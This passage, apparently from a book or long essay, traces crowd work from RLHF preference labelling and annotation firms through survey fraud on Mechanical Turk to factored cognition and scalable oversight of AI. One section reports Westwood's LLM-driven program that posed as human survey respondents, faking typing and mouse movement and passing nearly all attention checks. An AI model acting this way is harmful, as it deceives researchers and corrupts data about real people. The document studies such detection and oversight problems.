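The dataset's designers responded by paying workers to write more than 50,000 questions that looked answerable from the paragraph but weren't. A system that had scored 86 per cent on the original questions scored 66 per cent on the new version. As with Kittur's rating task, better instructions improved the work, but this time people had to study what models had learned to find out what was wrong with the old instructions.

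### From labels to preferences

It is hard to write down what makes a chatbot's reply good, but people can usually say which of two replies they prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses these comparisons to train a model. In an early demonstration in 2017, Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons between short video clips, without anybody writing a formula for a good one.

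For a language model, people first compare several replies to the same request. Another model, called the reward model, then learns to give each reply a score *r* that fits their choices. The usual formula for the chance that a person prefers reply A to reply B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*_A − *r*_B))).

If A scores one point more than B, people should prefer A about 73 per cent of the time, and if it scores two points more, about 88 per cent. Finally, training adjusts the language model so that its replies get higher scores. People don't have to judge every new reply, because the reward model predicts what they would have chosen.

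To train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT described in 2022, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI after a screening test. They ranked four to nine replies at a time, and ranking nine replies gives 36 pairwise comparisons. People preferred the replies of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

This arrangement was very different from ImageNet's, which used 49,000 workers. The contractors could ask the researchers about difficult cases, and they needed to, since they agreed with each other on only about 73 per cent of comparisons. Many requests had no correct answer that a vote could identify, so the choice of contractors partly determined which answers the model was trained to give.

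As models improved, untrained people's work became less useful for training them. Companies began to pay doctors, lawyers, programmers and mathematicians to write hard problems and grade the answers. A doctor, for instance, might describe a patient, ask for a diagnosis and list what a good answer must mention. The company can then use the list to score thousands of answers. The doctor sees the whole problem and uses years of training, so this work has little in common with a microtask beyond producing data.

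### The labelling companies

By 2025, annotation was a large business. That June, Meta invested about $14.3 billion in Scale AI for a 49 per cent stake, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to work at Meta. Scale said the deal valued it at more than $29 billion. Its customers included Meta's competitors, who now had reason to worry that the tasks they sent Scale would reveal to Meta what they were working on. Reuters reported that Google, which had planned to pay Scale about $200 million that year, intended to take its work elsewhere. A month later, Scale cut 200 jobs, about 14 per cent of its staff.

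According to Reuters, Scale's rival Surge AI earned more than $1 billion in revenue in 2024, compared with $870 million at Scale, without raising money from outside investors. Mercor, which recruits specialists to train and test models, raised $350 million in October 2025 at a valuation of $10 billion. It said it was paying more than 30,000 people a total of over $1.5 million a day, at an average of more than $85 an hour.

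Mercor's rate is about 30 times what many people earned on Mechanical Turk, but that doesn't mean 30,000 people had well-paid full-time jobs. If these figures are accurate, $1.5 million a day pays for about 17,600 hours of work at $85 an hour, or roughly 35 minutes per person. Some presumably worked full days while others had no work.

Pay elsewhere could be very low. *Time* reported in 2023 that Kenyan workers who labelled violent and abusive text for OpenAI, through a contractor called Sama, took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour. In the United States, workers sued both Scale and Surge, alleging that the companies had wrongly classified them as independent contractors and underpaid them. Irani and Silberman had raised the same legal question about Mechanical Turk. In September 2025, Scale sued Mercor, alleging that a former Scale employee had taken confidential documents about Scale's customers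 to Mercor.

The people doing this work are still mostly unseen. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) classes the labelling of ImageNet as "ghost work", a term that the anthropologist Mary Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri use for such hidden labour. Higher pay for specialists has not changed this, since someone using a chatbot cannot know who graded its answers.

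### Whether data labelling absorbed the field

In terms of money and employment, human computation largely turned into data labelling. None of the other uses of crowds in this history produced a company as large as Scale or Surge. Crowd-powered word processors and chat assistants stayed small or shut down, and MobileWorks and Duolingo moved into other businesses. Oppenlaender and colleagues call paid crowdsourcing "enormously important and instrumental" to the recent progress of AI, citing image labels and human feedback.

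Contest sites also continued, and researchers kept using crowds for surveys and experiments. Much of the newer labelling is no longer crowdsourcing, because companies select and screen the workers instead of using an anonymous crowd. It still fits the definition of human computation, since the training process determines which judgments are needed and people supply them.

Annotation did not last as a main research topic. Oppenlaender and colleagues reviewed the 250 papers presented at the field's main conference between 2013 and 2024. In the early years, annotation was one of the conference's main subjects, along with quality control and incentives. From about 2018, as labelling was becoming a large industry, researchers there turned to explaining what AI systems do, making them fair, and helping people and AI make decisions together. In 2023, the words "crowd" and "worker" stopped appearing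 as a pair in titles and abstracts.

The conference is small, with 14 to 27 papers a year, and the map of its topics is based mainly on titles. People who study annotation may also have published at machine-learning conferences instead or joined the labelling companies, which the review would not show. But if labelling had absorbed the field's research, its share of the papers should have grown, and the review found that it fell.

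The order of events suggests that labelling came to dominate the business because of demand from deep learning, rather than the failure of other kinds of human computation. Snow and colleagues published their study in 2008, and most of ImageNet's labelling was finished by 2010, the year Soylent appeared, so labelling had succeeded before anyone knew whether crowds could do complex work. Deep learning also directly drove labelling's growth after 2012, because networks improved with more data, which gave companies a reason to buy more labels.

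Prices are further evidence that labelling was more than the work left over for crowds. Companies pay $85 an hour for it because they want particular people's knowledge and expect it to improve a valuable product.

The failure of the alternatives still mattered, mostly to the workers. If marketplaces like Daemo had grown, or if companies had regularly hired crowds to write and design, labelling would probably have become just as large, but good labellers might have moved on to editing or managing projects, as Kittur and colleagues had hoped. Instead, people who had labelled pictures for a few cents each had few other jobs to move to within crowd work, and the best-paid annotation went to people who had learned their skills elsewhere.

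## Bots, language models and the end of Mechanical Turk, 2018 to 2026

Requesters on Mechanical Turk usually knew only a worker's ID number, approval rate and stated country, whereas companies that pay doctors or lawyers to train AI know who is doing the work. Many of these requesters were academics running surveys, and in 2018 they found that some of their respondents were not where they claimed to be. After ChatGPT appeared, they often couldn't tell whether a person had written an answer.

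### The alarm of 2018

On 7 August 2018, a researcher asked in a Facebook group whether anyone else was getting more low-quality data. The third reply suggested "maybe a machine?", according to TurkPrime (2018), a company that sold tools for running studies on Mechanical Turk. Answers to open questions included "NICE" and "good study". Many of the bad answers came from the same few map coordinates, which made bots seem a likely explanation. *Data contamination on MTurk* (Ryan, 2018) reported similar answers in an experiment from mid-July, but left open whether bots or careless people had written them.

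TurkPrime traced about 60 of the repeated locations to server farms, buildings full of computers that people can connect through to hide where they are. According to Moss and Litman's *After the Bot Scare*, the company then sent survey invitations to 560 workers who had submitted most of their tasks through server farms. It compared more than 140 who replied with 100 other workers.

Everybody in both groups passed a reCAPTCHA test and a "honeypot", a second answer form that a program would fill in but a person could not see. When shown a picture of an aubergine, 89 per cent of the server-farm group called it a "brinjal", the Indian English word, while 95 per cent of the others called it an "eggplant". The server-farm group also took nearly twice as long to complete the survey, which would be odd for a program built to earn money quickly. Moss and Litman concluded that the server-farm group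 were people outside the United States, probably in India, taking surveys meant for Americans.

TurkPrime sold tools for blocking such workers, so it had an interest in this explanation, but academic researchers reached a similar one. Kennedy, Clifford and colleagues (2020), in *The shape of and solutions to the MTurk quality crisis*, checked the internet addresses of nearly 25,000 respondents to their own earlier surveys. About 20 per cent of respondents in the summer and autumn of 2018 had a hidden or foreign location. The share was already more than 15 per cent in April 2015, so the problem had existed for years before anybody warned about it. Among the foreign respondents whose country was visible, more were in Venezuela than in India.

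In a new survey of 576 people, Kennedy and colleagues' quality checks flagged only 24 per cent of those who hid their location, compared with 3 per cent of ordinary respondents. People who hid their location spent an average of 135 seconds on four questions about American politics, while ordinary respondents spent 30, so many had probably looked up the answers.

Ahler, Roush and Sood (*The micro-task market for lemons*, 2021) also found no sign of a bot epidemic, but judged 25 to 35 per cent of their data from 2018 to 2020 to be of doubtful quality. In their 2018 survey, 5.5 per cent of respondents said they were deaf, more than 14 times the national rate. Bad answers made the effect in one of their experiments look 28 per cent smaller. A researcher needs about 1.9 times as many respondents (1/0.72²) to detect the smaller effect as reliably.

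They argued that Mechanical Turk's design encouraged this. A requester can check a picture label against a known answer, but can't check someone's stated opinions that way. Approving a doubtful survey cost a few cents, while rejecting it could bring a bad review on Turkopticon. Many researchers therefore approved everything, which made approval rates a poor guide to quality. Turkopticon protected honest workers from unfair rejections, but it probably also helped dishonest workers keep a good record a little more easily.

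### Workers who used language models

Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that 33 to 46 per cent of workers on one Mechanical Turk task had used a language model. Workers were paid a dollar to summarise a medical abstract in about 100 words, which is slow work for a person but easy for ChatGPT. The estimate comes from 46 summaries by 44 workers.

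To detect machine-written summaries, the researchers trained a program on 128 summaries that workers had written before ChatGPT existed and 320 that ChatGPT had written from the task's instructions. The program was right 97 per cent of the time on abstracts it had not seen. It then gave each of the 46 new summaries a probability of being machine-written. The probability was above 50 per cent for 21 of them and above 98 per cent for 15. Those two cutoffs produce the range of 33 to 46 per cent. Allowing for the small sample as well, the share could be anywhere from 20 to 61 per cent.

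The researchers also recorded keystrokes. The program classified as human all five summaries that workers had typed without pasting anything. This is weak evidence, because a program that wrongly flagged a third of human summaries would still classify all five correctly about 13 per cent of the time. The pasted summaries are better evidence. In 13 of them, the longest passage shared with the original abstract was less than a tenth of the abstract's length, so most of the pasted text had probably come from somewhere else. The program flagged ten of these.

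News coverage often left out these limits. For example, TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026) reported that as many as 46 per cent of Mechanical Turk workers used AI models for their tasks. The study behind that figure covered only one task, which the researchers had chosen partly because models were good at it.

A larger study on another platform, Prolific, got a similar result a few weeks later. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (Veselovsky, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) estimated that about a third of 161 workers had used a model for the same kind of summary. In a follow-up experiment with 720 people, asking workers directly not to use a model, and showing the abstract as an image so that they couldn't copy it, cut the estimated share from 27.6 to 15.9 per cent. Asking them to use their own words made almost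 no difference.

The machine-written summaries kept 40 per cent of the abstracts' important keywords, compared with 31 per cent for the human ones, and might have satisfied a requester who only wanted good summaries. But they were also much more alike, and they would have been useless for the original study, which examined how information gets lost as people pass a message along.

In a survey of around 800 Prolific users reported by TechRound, nearly a third said they had used AI to answer at least some survey questions. Many of them used it only occasionally, so this doesn't mean that a third of survey answers came from a model.

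### Models as annotators

If workers were going to ask a model, requesters could ask it themselves for less money. In 2023, Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli had ChatGPT label 6,183 tweets and news articles, for example by topic or by the author's position on an issue. Judged against the labels of trained research assistants, ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate than Mechanical Turk workers and cost about a thirtieth as much. The same year, Törnberg found that GPT-4 was better than both crowd workers and experts at identifying a politician's party from a tweet. This result is especially useful because party membership is a matter of record, so the correct answers did not depend on anyone's judgment.

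Later comparisons were more mixed. Ziems and colleagues tested 13 models on 25 social science tasks and reported in 2024 that the models did not beat the best programs trained specifically for classification. He, Huang (who had earlier run Chorus) and colleagues thought previous studies had been unfair to the crowd because they compared models with individual workers or with badly run crowds. They paid 415 Mechanical Turk workers to label parts of sentences from scientific articles, collected 40 labels for each part and tried eight ways of combining them. The best crowd result was 81.5 per cent accurate, compared with 83.6 per cent for GPT-4 alone. Combining the crowd's labels with GPT-4's raised accuracy to 87.5 per cent, so the workers still contributed knowledge that the model lacked.

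By 2025, researchers were studying how using language models to label data affected the conclusions drawn from it. Baumann and colleagues used 18 models to redo 37 annotation tasks from published social science studies, then tested more than 2,000 hypotheses with the resulting labels. Even with the best models, about one in three hypotheses led to a different conclusion than it did with human labels. A model can label most items correctly and still create or hide a difference between groups if its mistakes are more common in one group than another.

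Calderon and colleagues proposed a stricter test for deciding whether a model can replace human annotators. A researcher leaves out each annotator in turn and checks whether the model or that person agrees better with the others. The model passes if it does at least as well as the person in half or more of these comparisons, after an allowance for its lower cost. On ten datasets, models could replace people for some tasks but not others.

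All tests of this kind need annotators who work without a model. Suppose that a model agrees with unaided workers 70 per cent of the time. If a third of the workers paste in that model's answers, its measured agreement with the crowd rises to 80 per cent, although the model has not improved. Majority voting doesn't solve the problem, because with three workers per question, at least two will have used the model on about 26 per cent of questions, and the majority answer will then be the model's. The calculation assumes that everyone uses the same model, but different models often make similar mistakes.

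People are still most clearly needed in research about people. A social scientist who wants to know what the public thinks about climate change can't use a model's answers instead, however plausible they are. Veselovsky and colleagues advise researchers to worry most about model-generated answers when they want to capture the variety of human opinion, since models tend to give similar ones. People are also needed to decide what a label means, as the team that rechecked ImageNet found in 2026, and to supply some answers without a model's help. Specialists can do this for difficult subjects, but a requester needs to know who they are and how they worked.

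### Programs that pass for survey respondents

*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) presents a program that could take an entire survey by itself. It used a commercial OpenAI model and a prompt of about 500 words. Each time, the program gave the model an invented age, income, education and home state, along with its earlier answers. It also imitated human reading times, mouse movements and typing mistakes.

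The program passed 99.8 per cent of 6,000 standard attention checks. On a question where humans were supposed to type 17 and language models the first five digits of pi, it always typed 17. It also adjusted its apparent knowledge to the person it was playing, naming 95.5 per cent of state capitals correctly as someone with a postgraduate degree but 30 per cent as someone who had not finished high school.

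Westwood ran the program only on his own surveys, so his result shows that such fraud is possible but not how often it happens. Two preprints from 2026 tried to measure how common it is. For *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, Gordon and colleagues (2026) recruited 5,200 respondents through ten platforms. Their detector flagged 11 to 16 per cent of the respondents from Mechanical Turk and at most 1 per cent of those from any other platform. The flagged answers were poor and looked more like the work of old-fashioned bots than of language models.

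Prolific funded the study, built the detector and employed some of the researchers. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that in a trial the detector correctly classified 125 surveys completed by AI and 124 completed by people. Westwood objected that outsiders could not check these claims because Prolific had not released the detector. The same researchers had three chatbots take the survey, and they did better than people on nearly all the measures of quality. A requester who keeps only the most careful and consistent answers might therefore favour the chatbots' answers.

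Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) got much higher figures in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. On seven platforms, between 6 and 41 per cent of participants failed their tests for AI, compared with 2.4 per cent of people tested in person. The failure rate was 6 per cent on Prolific, 10 per cent on CloudResearch and 40 per cent on Mechanical Turk, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*.

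The number of fully automated respondents is uncertain, because the two studies used different tests and some of the people who failed may have been careless or had help from a chatbot. But both studies found far more suspicious answers on Mechanical Turk than on Prolific. Prolific did not help design Zhang and colleagues' tests, as far as their published account shows.

### The closing of Mechanical Turk

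Amazon closed Mechanical Turk in two stages. In early July 2026, it announced that the platform would take no new customers from 30 July. SiliconANGLE's *Amazon's Mechanical Turk service now on life support* (2026) quotes Amazon as saying that the change would not affect existing users. By 28 August, Amazon had announced that it would close the platform to everyone, and it did so permanently on 30 September.

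HITs that workers had not submitted by then expired. Amazon gave requesters until 30 October to approve or reject finished work, after which it would approve the rest automatically. Amazon's data-labelling service, SageMaker Ground Truth, also lost access to Mechanical Turk's workers.

Amazon gave no specific reason for the closure. One possible explanation is that models could now do much of the simple work. Another is that clients who still needed people had moved to companies that selected and checked their workers, such as Prolific or the labelling companies. Krista Pawloski, a worker and organiser with Turkopticon, said the platform had been declining as Amazon seemed to invest less in it.

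These explanations fit together, since neglect would make it harder to keep out fraud, and fraud would drive away clients. Language models were probably not the only cause, because researchers were complaining about the data four years before ChatGPT. Amazon has not published the figures that could settle the matter, such as the number of tasks requesters posted each year, which would show when the decline began.

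Pawloski said that some insurance and travel companies still relied on the platform for data work at the end, and that some people still worked there more or less full time. They had a little over a month to find an alternative.

### How the research field changed

The field's main conference had moved away from crowd work well before Mechanical Turk closed. It met each year as a workshop from 2009 to 2012 and as the Conference on Human Computation and Crowdsourcing (HCOMP) from 2013 to 2024. Oppenlaender and colleagues reviewed the conference's 250 papers and asked whether the field had gone through a paradigm shift, the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's term for a change in a science's basic assumptions.

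They used a language model to turn each paper's title into a list of numbers, so that titles with similar meanings got similar lists. Averaging the lists for one year gives that year's centroid, a rough summary of what the conference was about. The distance between the centroids **a** and **b** of two consecutive years is

1 − (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|),

which is 0 if they point in the same direction and grows as the topics move apart. A sudden change in the field should appear as one unusually large distance.

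Oppenlaender and colleagues found that the shift from labelling towards human-AI decision-making, which began around 2018, was gradual. It was visible by 2019, so ChatGPT can't have started it, though it may have accelerated the change. They concluded that no paradigm shift had happened so far, but thought the field might be entering what Kuhn called a crisis, when researchers begin to doubt their field's assumptions.

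The method could easily have missed a sudden change. The conference is so small that a few unusual titles can noticeably move the centroid, and nobody knows how large a jump would count as a paradigm shift. Titles also reveal little about methods. A paper on labelling photographs would have much the same title whether a crowd or a model did the work, yet the move from crowds to models is the change that matters most to the field.

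In 2026, HCOMP kept its initials but became the ACM Conference on Human-AI Complementarity and Alignment. Its organisers scheduled the first meeting under the new name for 27 to 30 September, and Mechanical Turk closed on the 30th. The call for papers, sent to a crowdsourcing mailing list (He 2026, *CFP*), still includes crowdsourcing and human computation among its topics. Other topics are the division of labour between people and AI, and "scalable human oversight", which means finding ways for people to supervise AI systems whose work they could not check piece by piece.

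## What the record shows about factored cognition

When work is too large for one person to check, people can supervise it only by dividing the checking. Factored cognition is a proposal for how to divide it. Ought, a non-profit research group that tested the idea, set out to answer difficult questions by splitting the thinking among agents "who don't know the big picture" (Ought, 2018).

### A tree of people consulting copies of themselves

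Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described an idealised version of factored cognition in 2016 and named it HCH, for "humans consulting HCH". A person gets a question and a short time to think about it, and can send smaller questions to copies of themselves. Each copy has the same amount of time and can ask further copies. The copies at the bottom answer directly, and those above them use the answers they get.

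For example, the person at the top might have to decide whether a 300-page bridge design is safe. They could ask one copy whether the design allows for the worst flood on record and another whether the steel can carry the planned load. The first copy could then ask a third how high the river has risen and a fourth how high the deck is, with nobody reading the whole design.

If H(*Q*, *X*) is the answer that a person gives to question *Q* with help from *X*, the definition is

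HCH(*Q*) = H(*Q*, HCH).

Since the definition refers to itself, the tree has no fixed depth, and nobody could run it with real people. Christiano's iterated amplification is a plan to approximate the tree by training AI models. It starts with a model, A₀, trained to answer as the person would. In the amplification step, the person answers questions with the help of several copies of A₀. In the distillation step, a new model, A₁, learns to give those better answers by itself. The two steps then repeat with copies of A₁, and each round adds a level to the tree. If the person asks two questions each time, the model after 20 rounds would be imitating 2²¹ − 1, or about 2.1 million, short periods of human thought. In practice, each model would copy the answers imperfectly, and later models could inherit the mistakes.

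One reason for the short time limit, according to a reader commenting on Goldhaber and Evans's *Solving math problems by relay*, is that it is much easier to collect examples of what a person does in ten minutes than in ten years. The same reader points out that the resulting system must also be about as capable as AI built in other ways, or developers will have a strong incentive to use the alternatives.

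### Why it matters for supervising AI

If an AI system knows more than its supervisor, the supervisor may approve an answer because it is convincing rather than because it is right. Factored cognition offers a way to avoid this. If the judgment "this bridge design is safe" reduces to many small judgments that people can make reliably, they can together oversee a system that knows more than any of them. They only have to evaluate the AI's solutions in small pieces, not solve every hard problem that way.

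People can split any computation into small steps if somebody knows the procedure for it. Ought (2018) built Affable, a program that records how a person answers questions and reuses those steps. Derek Elkins, an engineer at Ought, used it to evaluate expressions in the lambda calculus, a tiny language that can express any computer program. After he had worked through two small examples, Affable could evaluate every later expression without him. But Elkins already knew the rules, as de Prony's mathematicians knew the method of differences. Nobody has such a procedure for deciding whether a policy is wise, and even if one exists, it might take far too many steps.

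### The pessimistic argument

The history of crowd work suggests an argument against factored cognition:

1. Crowd research was a large trial of splitting up thinking among people who each saw only a part.
2. It succeeded with labelling, but mostly failed with complex work.
3. The failures came from the splitting.
4. Factored cognition depends on the same kind of splitting, so it will probably fail too.

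Human computation was tried at large scale mainly on simple tasks. Workers labelled millions of pictures, but only a few research groups tried to divide up the work of writing essays, plans or news stories, usually on small budgets. CrowdForge's test of encyclopedia writing, for example, produced only five articles. Only Turkomatic came close to HCH's procedure, because its workers could decide how to split a request. These experiments are a small sample from which to judge trees of thousands or millions of people.

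Critics can also point to ordinary companies, which have tried dividing work on a much larger scale. Firms have strong financial reasons to divide work efficiently, and many employ capable people who want the project to succeed. Even so, colleagues who design a product together often have to explain their parts to each other constantly, because a problem with one component may be easiest to solve by changing another. In one respect this is better evidence than the crowd experiments, since the people are neither strangers nor badly paid. But companies have no reason to stop an engineer from seeing the whole product, so their experience shows that sharing context takes less effort than working without it and leaves open whether people could work without it.

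It is broadly true that complex work failed, although crowds did well when its parts hardly depended on each other.

The claim that splitting caused the failures is the most doubtful, because crowd workers had many other disadvantages. *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing* (2021) cites a median wage of $2.54 an hour on Mechanical Turk. It estimates that workers spent about two and a quarter months of full-time work on poorly paid tasks to qualify for better ones. Requesters gave them only a few lines of instructions and could seldom afford more than a few workers per step. HCH assumes any number of capable, willing people who could train for months.

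The table sorts some of the failures described earlier by whether such people would have avoided them.

| What went wrong | Would capable, willing people fix it? |
|---|---|
| Workers pasted the same useless comment on every Wikipedia article | Yes |
| Soylent's workers did not know what "GUI" meant | Yes |
| Two of Soylent's workers made good cuts that did not fit together | Only if somebody saw both |
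| Flash teams found that their plan no longer suited the project | Only if they could change the plan |
| Most workers misjudged the same hotel listings | Partly, but copies of one person would still share mistakes |
| Thousands of acceptable sentences contained a pattern that models could exploit | Only if somebody looked at the whole set |

Three problems remain even with excellent workers: lost context, decisions made too early about how the parts connect, and errors that checking each part separately can't reveal. In the bridge example, the person checking the flood level might use a deck height of 12 metres while the person checking the load uses 10 metres. Both could calculate correctly and report that the bridge is safe.

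An unlimited supply of people would help with some of this. If the 300-page design has 150 two-page sections, there are 11,175 pairs of sections, and a large enough tree could have someone compare each pair. That would catch a disagreement over the height of the deck. But some errors only show up when someone considers five sections together, and there are about 592 million sets of five. The people choosing which sets to examine would need good judgment and some idea of how the whole design works.

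The flash teams are the best evidence that splitting up work can itself cause failure, because their members were skilled and decently paid, but they had to follow fixed plans. HCH avoids this rigidity because a person can ask new questions after seeing the first answers, and a copy can reply that a question rests on a mistake. But the person who hears about the mistake may still see too little of the project to know what else has to change.

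If everyone is a copy of the same person, communication should be easier, because the copies have no rival interests and already understand each other's habits. But they also share blind spots, so asking five of them the same question may be little better than asking one.

### Ought's experiments with fragments

Ought tested factored cognition directly, with participants who were more motivated than most crowd workers. Its early experiments were exploratory, and Ought did not claim they settled whether the idea worked.

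In the relay experiment, 103 volunteer programmers worked on mathematical programming puzzles from the website Project Euler between September and November 2018. Each had ten minutes before passing their notes and code to someone who had not seen the earlier work. They attempted 40 problems and solved four. Goldhaber and Evans estimated that a player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per problem.

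One chain reached 41 people without solving its problem, probably because of a single faulty line of code that nobody found in a ten-minute turn. One participant recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step, and sometimes spending the whole turn reading. They made the most progress when an earlier participant had left a separate task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

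The groups solved four of the 40 problems, partly because they worked for only 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes, or about seven turns, per problem. Many of the problems would have stayed unsolved in that time even if the relay had been as fast as one person working alone. The relay also differed from HCH in that everyone could see the original problem and people worked one after another. It shows that handing over unfinished work takes a lot of extra time, but it is weaker evidence about dividing a problem into separate questions.

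Mosaic, another of Ought's programs, arranged questions and subquestions in a tree. In late 2018, seven to ten people from OpenAI, MIRI and similar organisations took part in each of seven one-hour sessions. They mostly answered reading questions from the SAT, the American college admission test, usually with 90 seconds for each piece of work. Questions that would take one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours this way, so the groups finished only a few. Ought thought its participants could learn to solve such questions reliably with more time and practice. It provisionally said that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard".

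Ought then turned to factored evaluation, which splits up the work of judging an answer instead of producing one. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) explains that dividing any interesting task required extremely large trees of subtasks, and that checking an answer is often easier than producing one. Checking a finished Sudoku, for instance, is much easier than solving one.

In the new experiments, a judge had to decide which of two answers about a music review was honest. The judge could read at most 650 characters, so could never read the whole review. Two experts who had read it each defended one answer, and one of them was trying to deceive the judge. Neither could misquote the review. The judge could ask up to six questions, and for each one a different judge decided in the same way which expert's reply to believe.

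These trees also grew too large. One had 42 subquestions and 195 assignments shared among 22 people, and ran for more than two months without reaching an answer. Ought had hoped that good strategies would emerge as people tried to win, but concluded that a few people needed to work on strategies full time. By October 2019, Ought had not shown that the method worked reliably.

### Evaluating arguments one step at a time

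*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) reports the most informative of these tests. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then supported the claim, even if it was false, with smaller claims and quotations. Another expert chose quotations that counted against it.

The judges did not read the review. Some saw one smaller claim with its quotations and estimated how likely it was to be true. Others saw the main claim and estimated its probability, assuming all the smaller claims were true. At least four people judged each step, and the method accepted the main claim only if every step passed.

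The analysis covers 49 such trees and 2,722 judgments, including some from simpler versions of the test. Judges did no better than chance without evidence. With the two-level arguments, the method accepted ten of the 24 true claims and only one of the 25 false ones. So 91 per cent of the claims it accepted were true, but it rejected more than half of the true claims.

This is a promising result for judges who saw so little, but the rules for combining their estimates were chosen after the fact. *Evaluating Arguments* reports that at another setting only 60 per cent of accepted claims were true, not much better than the 49 per cent expected from accepting every claim. The experts also picked claims they thought a two-level argument could support well. Most importantly, two levels did not clearly do better than one. The experiment therefore neither confirmed nor refuted the prediction of factored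 cognition that extra levels let people with little context judge harder questions.

The mistakes show the limits of judging a claim from short quotations. In one case, the false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the activists "kids" and "brats", which the reviewer meant as insults to immature adults. The evidence that they were adults was scattered through the review, and no 200-character quotation could show it. In another case, a paragraph was favourable as a whole, but no single sentence in it conveyed much about how good the film was. Judges also overlooked missing evidence, because each quotation they saw looked relevant.

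These failures resemble those of the crowd systems, even though the experts knew the purpose of the experiment and nobody was rushing through tasks for a few cents. This supports the view that splitting a task itself causes context to be lost. But judges were allowed to read very little, and the objecting expert could only quote the review, not explain what was wrong. Ought proposed larger trees and written objections as remedies but had not tested them.

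The researcher Wei Dai commented on Owain Evans's forum post about this experiment, asking why no further updates had followed and describing the reported results as not very conclusive. Ought later moved on to Elicit, an AI tool for finding and summarising research papers.

### Summarising books from summaries

In 2021, Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI tried a similar approach with a language model. They split a book into passages and trained a version of GPT-3 to summarise each one. The model then summarised groups of those summaries, repeating this until one summary covered the book. People trained the model by writing and comparing summaries of short texts, so they could give feedback on any step without reading the whole book.

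The researchers tested the method on 40 popular books published in 2020. People who had read the books rated the best model's summaries six out of seven, about the average for human summaries, roughly 5 per cent of the time, and five out of seven about 15 per cent of the time. The summaries often read like lists of events, with little sense of how the story fitted together.

The result shows that people can train a model to do a long task by judging short pieces of it. But working in pieces can lose details that matter later. For example, a model that sees only chapter two may leave out a broken clock that solves the murder in chapter 30, and no later step can recover it. The task was also unusually easy to split, because a book already comes in order and every level of summarising uses the same instruction. Models can now read a whole book at once, so nobody needs this method to produce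 a summary, but people still need a way to check a summary without reading the book.

### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports the most impressive recent success of decomposition. Its system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *D* disks takes 2^*D* − 1 moves, which is 1,048,575 for 20 disks. Models that tried to write out the whole solution usually failed beyond five or six disks.

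MAKER uses each call to a language model to make one move. The model receives the current position and the rule for choosing the next move, and returns the move and the new position. MAKER samples answers until one has *k* more votes than any other. It also discards answers with warning signs such as the wrong format, because a model that gets the format wrong has often made other mistakes.

If each answer is right with probability *p*, and the only competitor is a single wrong answer, the right one wins with probability

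*p*^*k* / (*p*^*k* + (1 − *p*)^*k*).

A model that is right 99 per cent of the time would almost certainly make a mistake within the first few hundred moves. If it instead answers each move repeatedly until one answer leads by three votes, the formula gives about a 34 per cent chance of getting all 1,048,575 moves right. A lead of four raises the chance to about 99 per cent and takes an average of about four answers per move. The number of votes needed per move therefore grows very slowly compared with the length of the task, and Meyerson and colleagues found that fairly small, cheap models were good enough.

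This answers a common objection to long chains, that small errors must eventually ruin them. But it depends on the right answer being the most likely one at every step. If a wrong move were the model's most likely answer in one position in 100,000, the puzzle would contain about ten such positions, and voting would make those mistakes more certain.

The puzzle also avoids the difficulties that crowds faced elsewhere. The designers knew the rule in advance, each position contains everything needed for the next move, and every move has one right answer. Meyerson and colleagues took the steps as given and left open the problem of finding good decompositions. MAKER's task is closer to computing de Prony's tables than to writing an essay. Its success is strong evidence that many limited workers can carry out a known procedure, but almost no evidence that they can make an open-ended judgment.

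### When several agents beat one

Comparisons between single models and teams of models provide more direct evidence about factored cognition. In June 2025, Anthropic reported that a lead model directing several others scored 90 per cent higher than a single model on the company's internal test of research tasks. The team could search for different facts at the same time, but it also processed far more text, which probably explains some of the gain. Anthropic considered such teams less suitable for tasks whose parts depend heavily on each other, including most programming.

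In December 2025, Yubin Kim and colleagues at Google, MIT and elsewhere published a more controlled comparison that gave single agents and teams similar budgets. Teams with a coordinator did about 81 per cent better than a single agent on financial analysis, where agents could examine revenue, costs and market conditions separately. On a planning task in which each step changed what was possible next, every kind of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse than a single agent.

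Crowds showed the same pattern, but boredom and resentment of low pay can't explain it in language models. The more likely explanation is that passing information between workers has drawbacks, which can outweigh the benefits when each step depends on the last. However, these teams had only a few agents, and their designers wanted good results rather than small, checkable steps. A method that does a task worse than a single agent could still be useful for supervising an agent.

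### How far each side should move

The failure of paid crowds is, on its own, only weak evidence against factored cognition, because they would probably have failed at complex work whether or not it was possible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone gives factored cognition a 50 per cent chance of working, and expects crowds to fail 80 per cent of the time if it works and 95 per cent if it doesn't. The failure should lower their estimate only to about 46 per cent. The flash teams, Ought's experiments and the comparisons between agents deserve more weight, because they rule out some of the other explanations for failure. They also count against factored cognition, although none of them tested a large tree of trained people.

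Supporters should give up the idea that splitting up a task is a general skill that people will learn once they have the right software. Turkomatic's workers did poorly without supervision, Ought's participants did not develop good strategies by playing, and the successful systems relied on designers who understood the whole job. Supporters should also stop expecting votes and checks on individual parts to catch errors in how the parts fit together.

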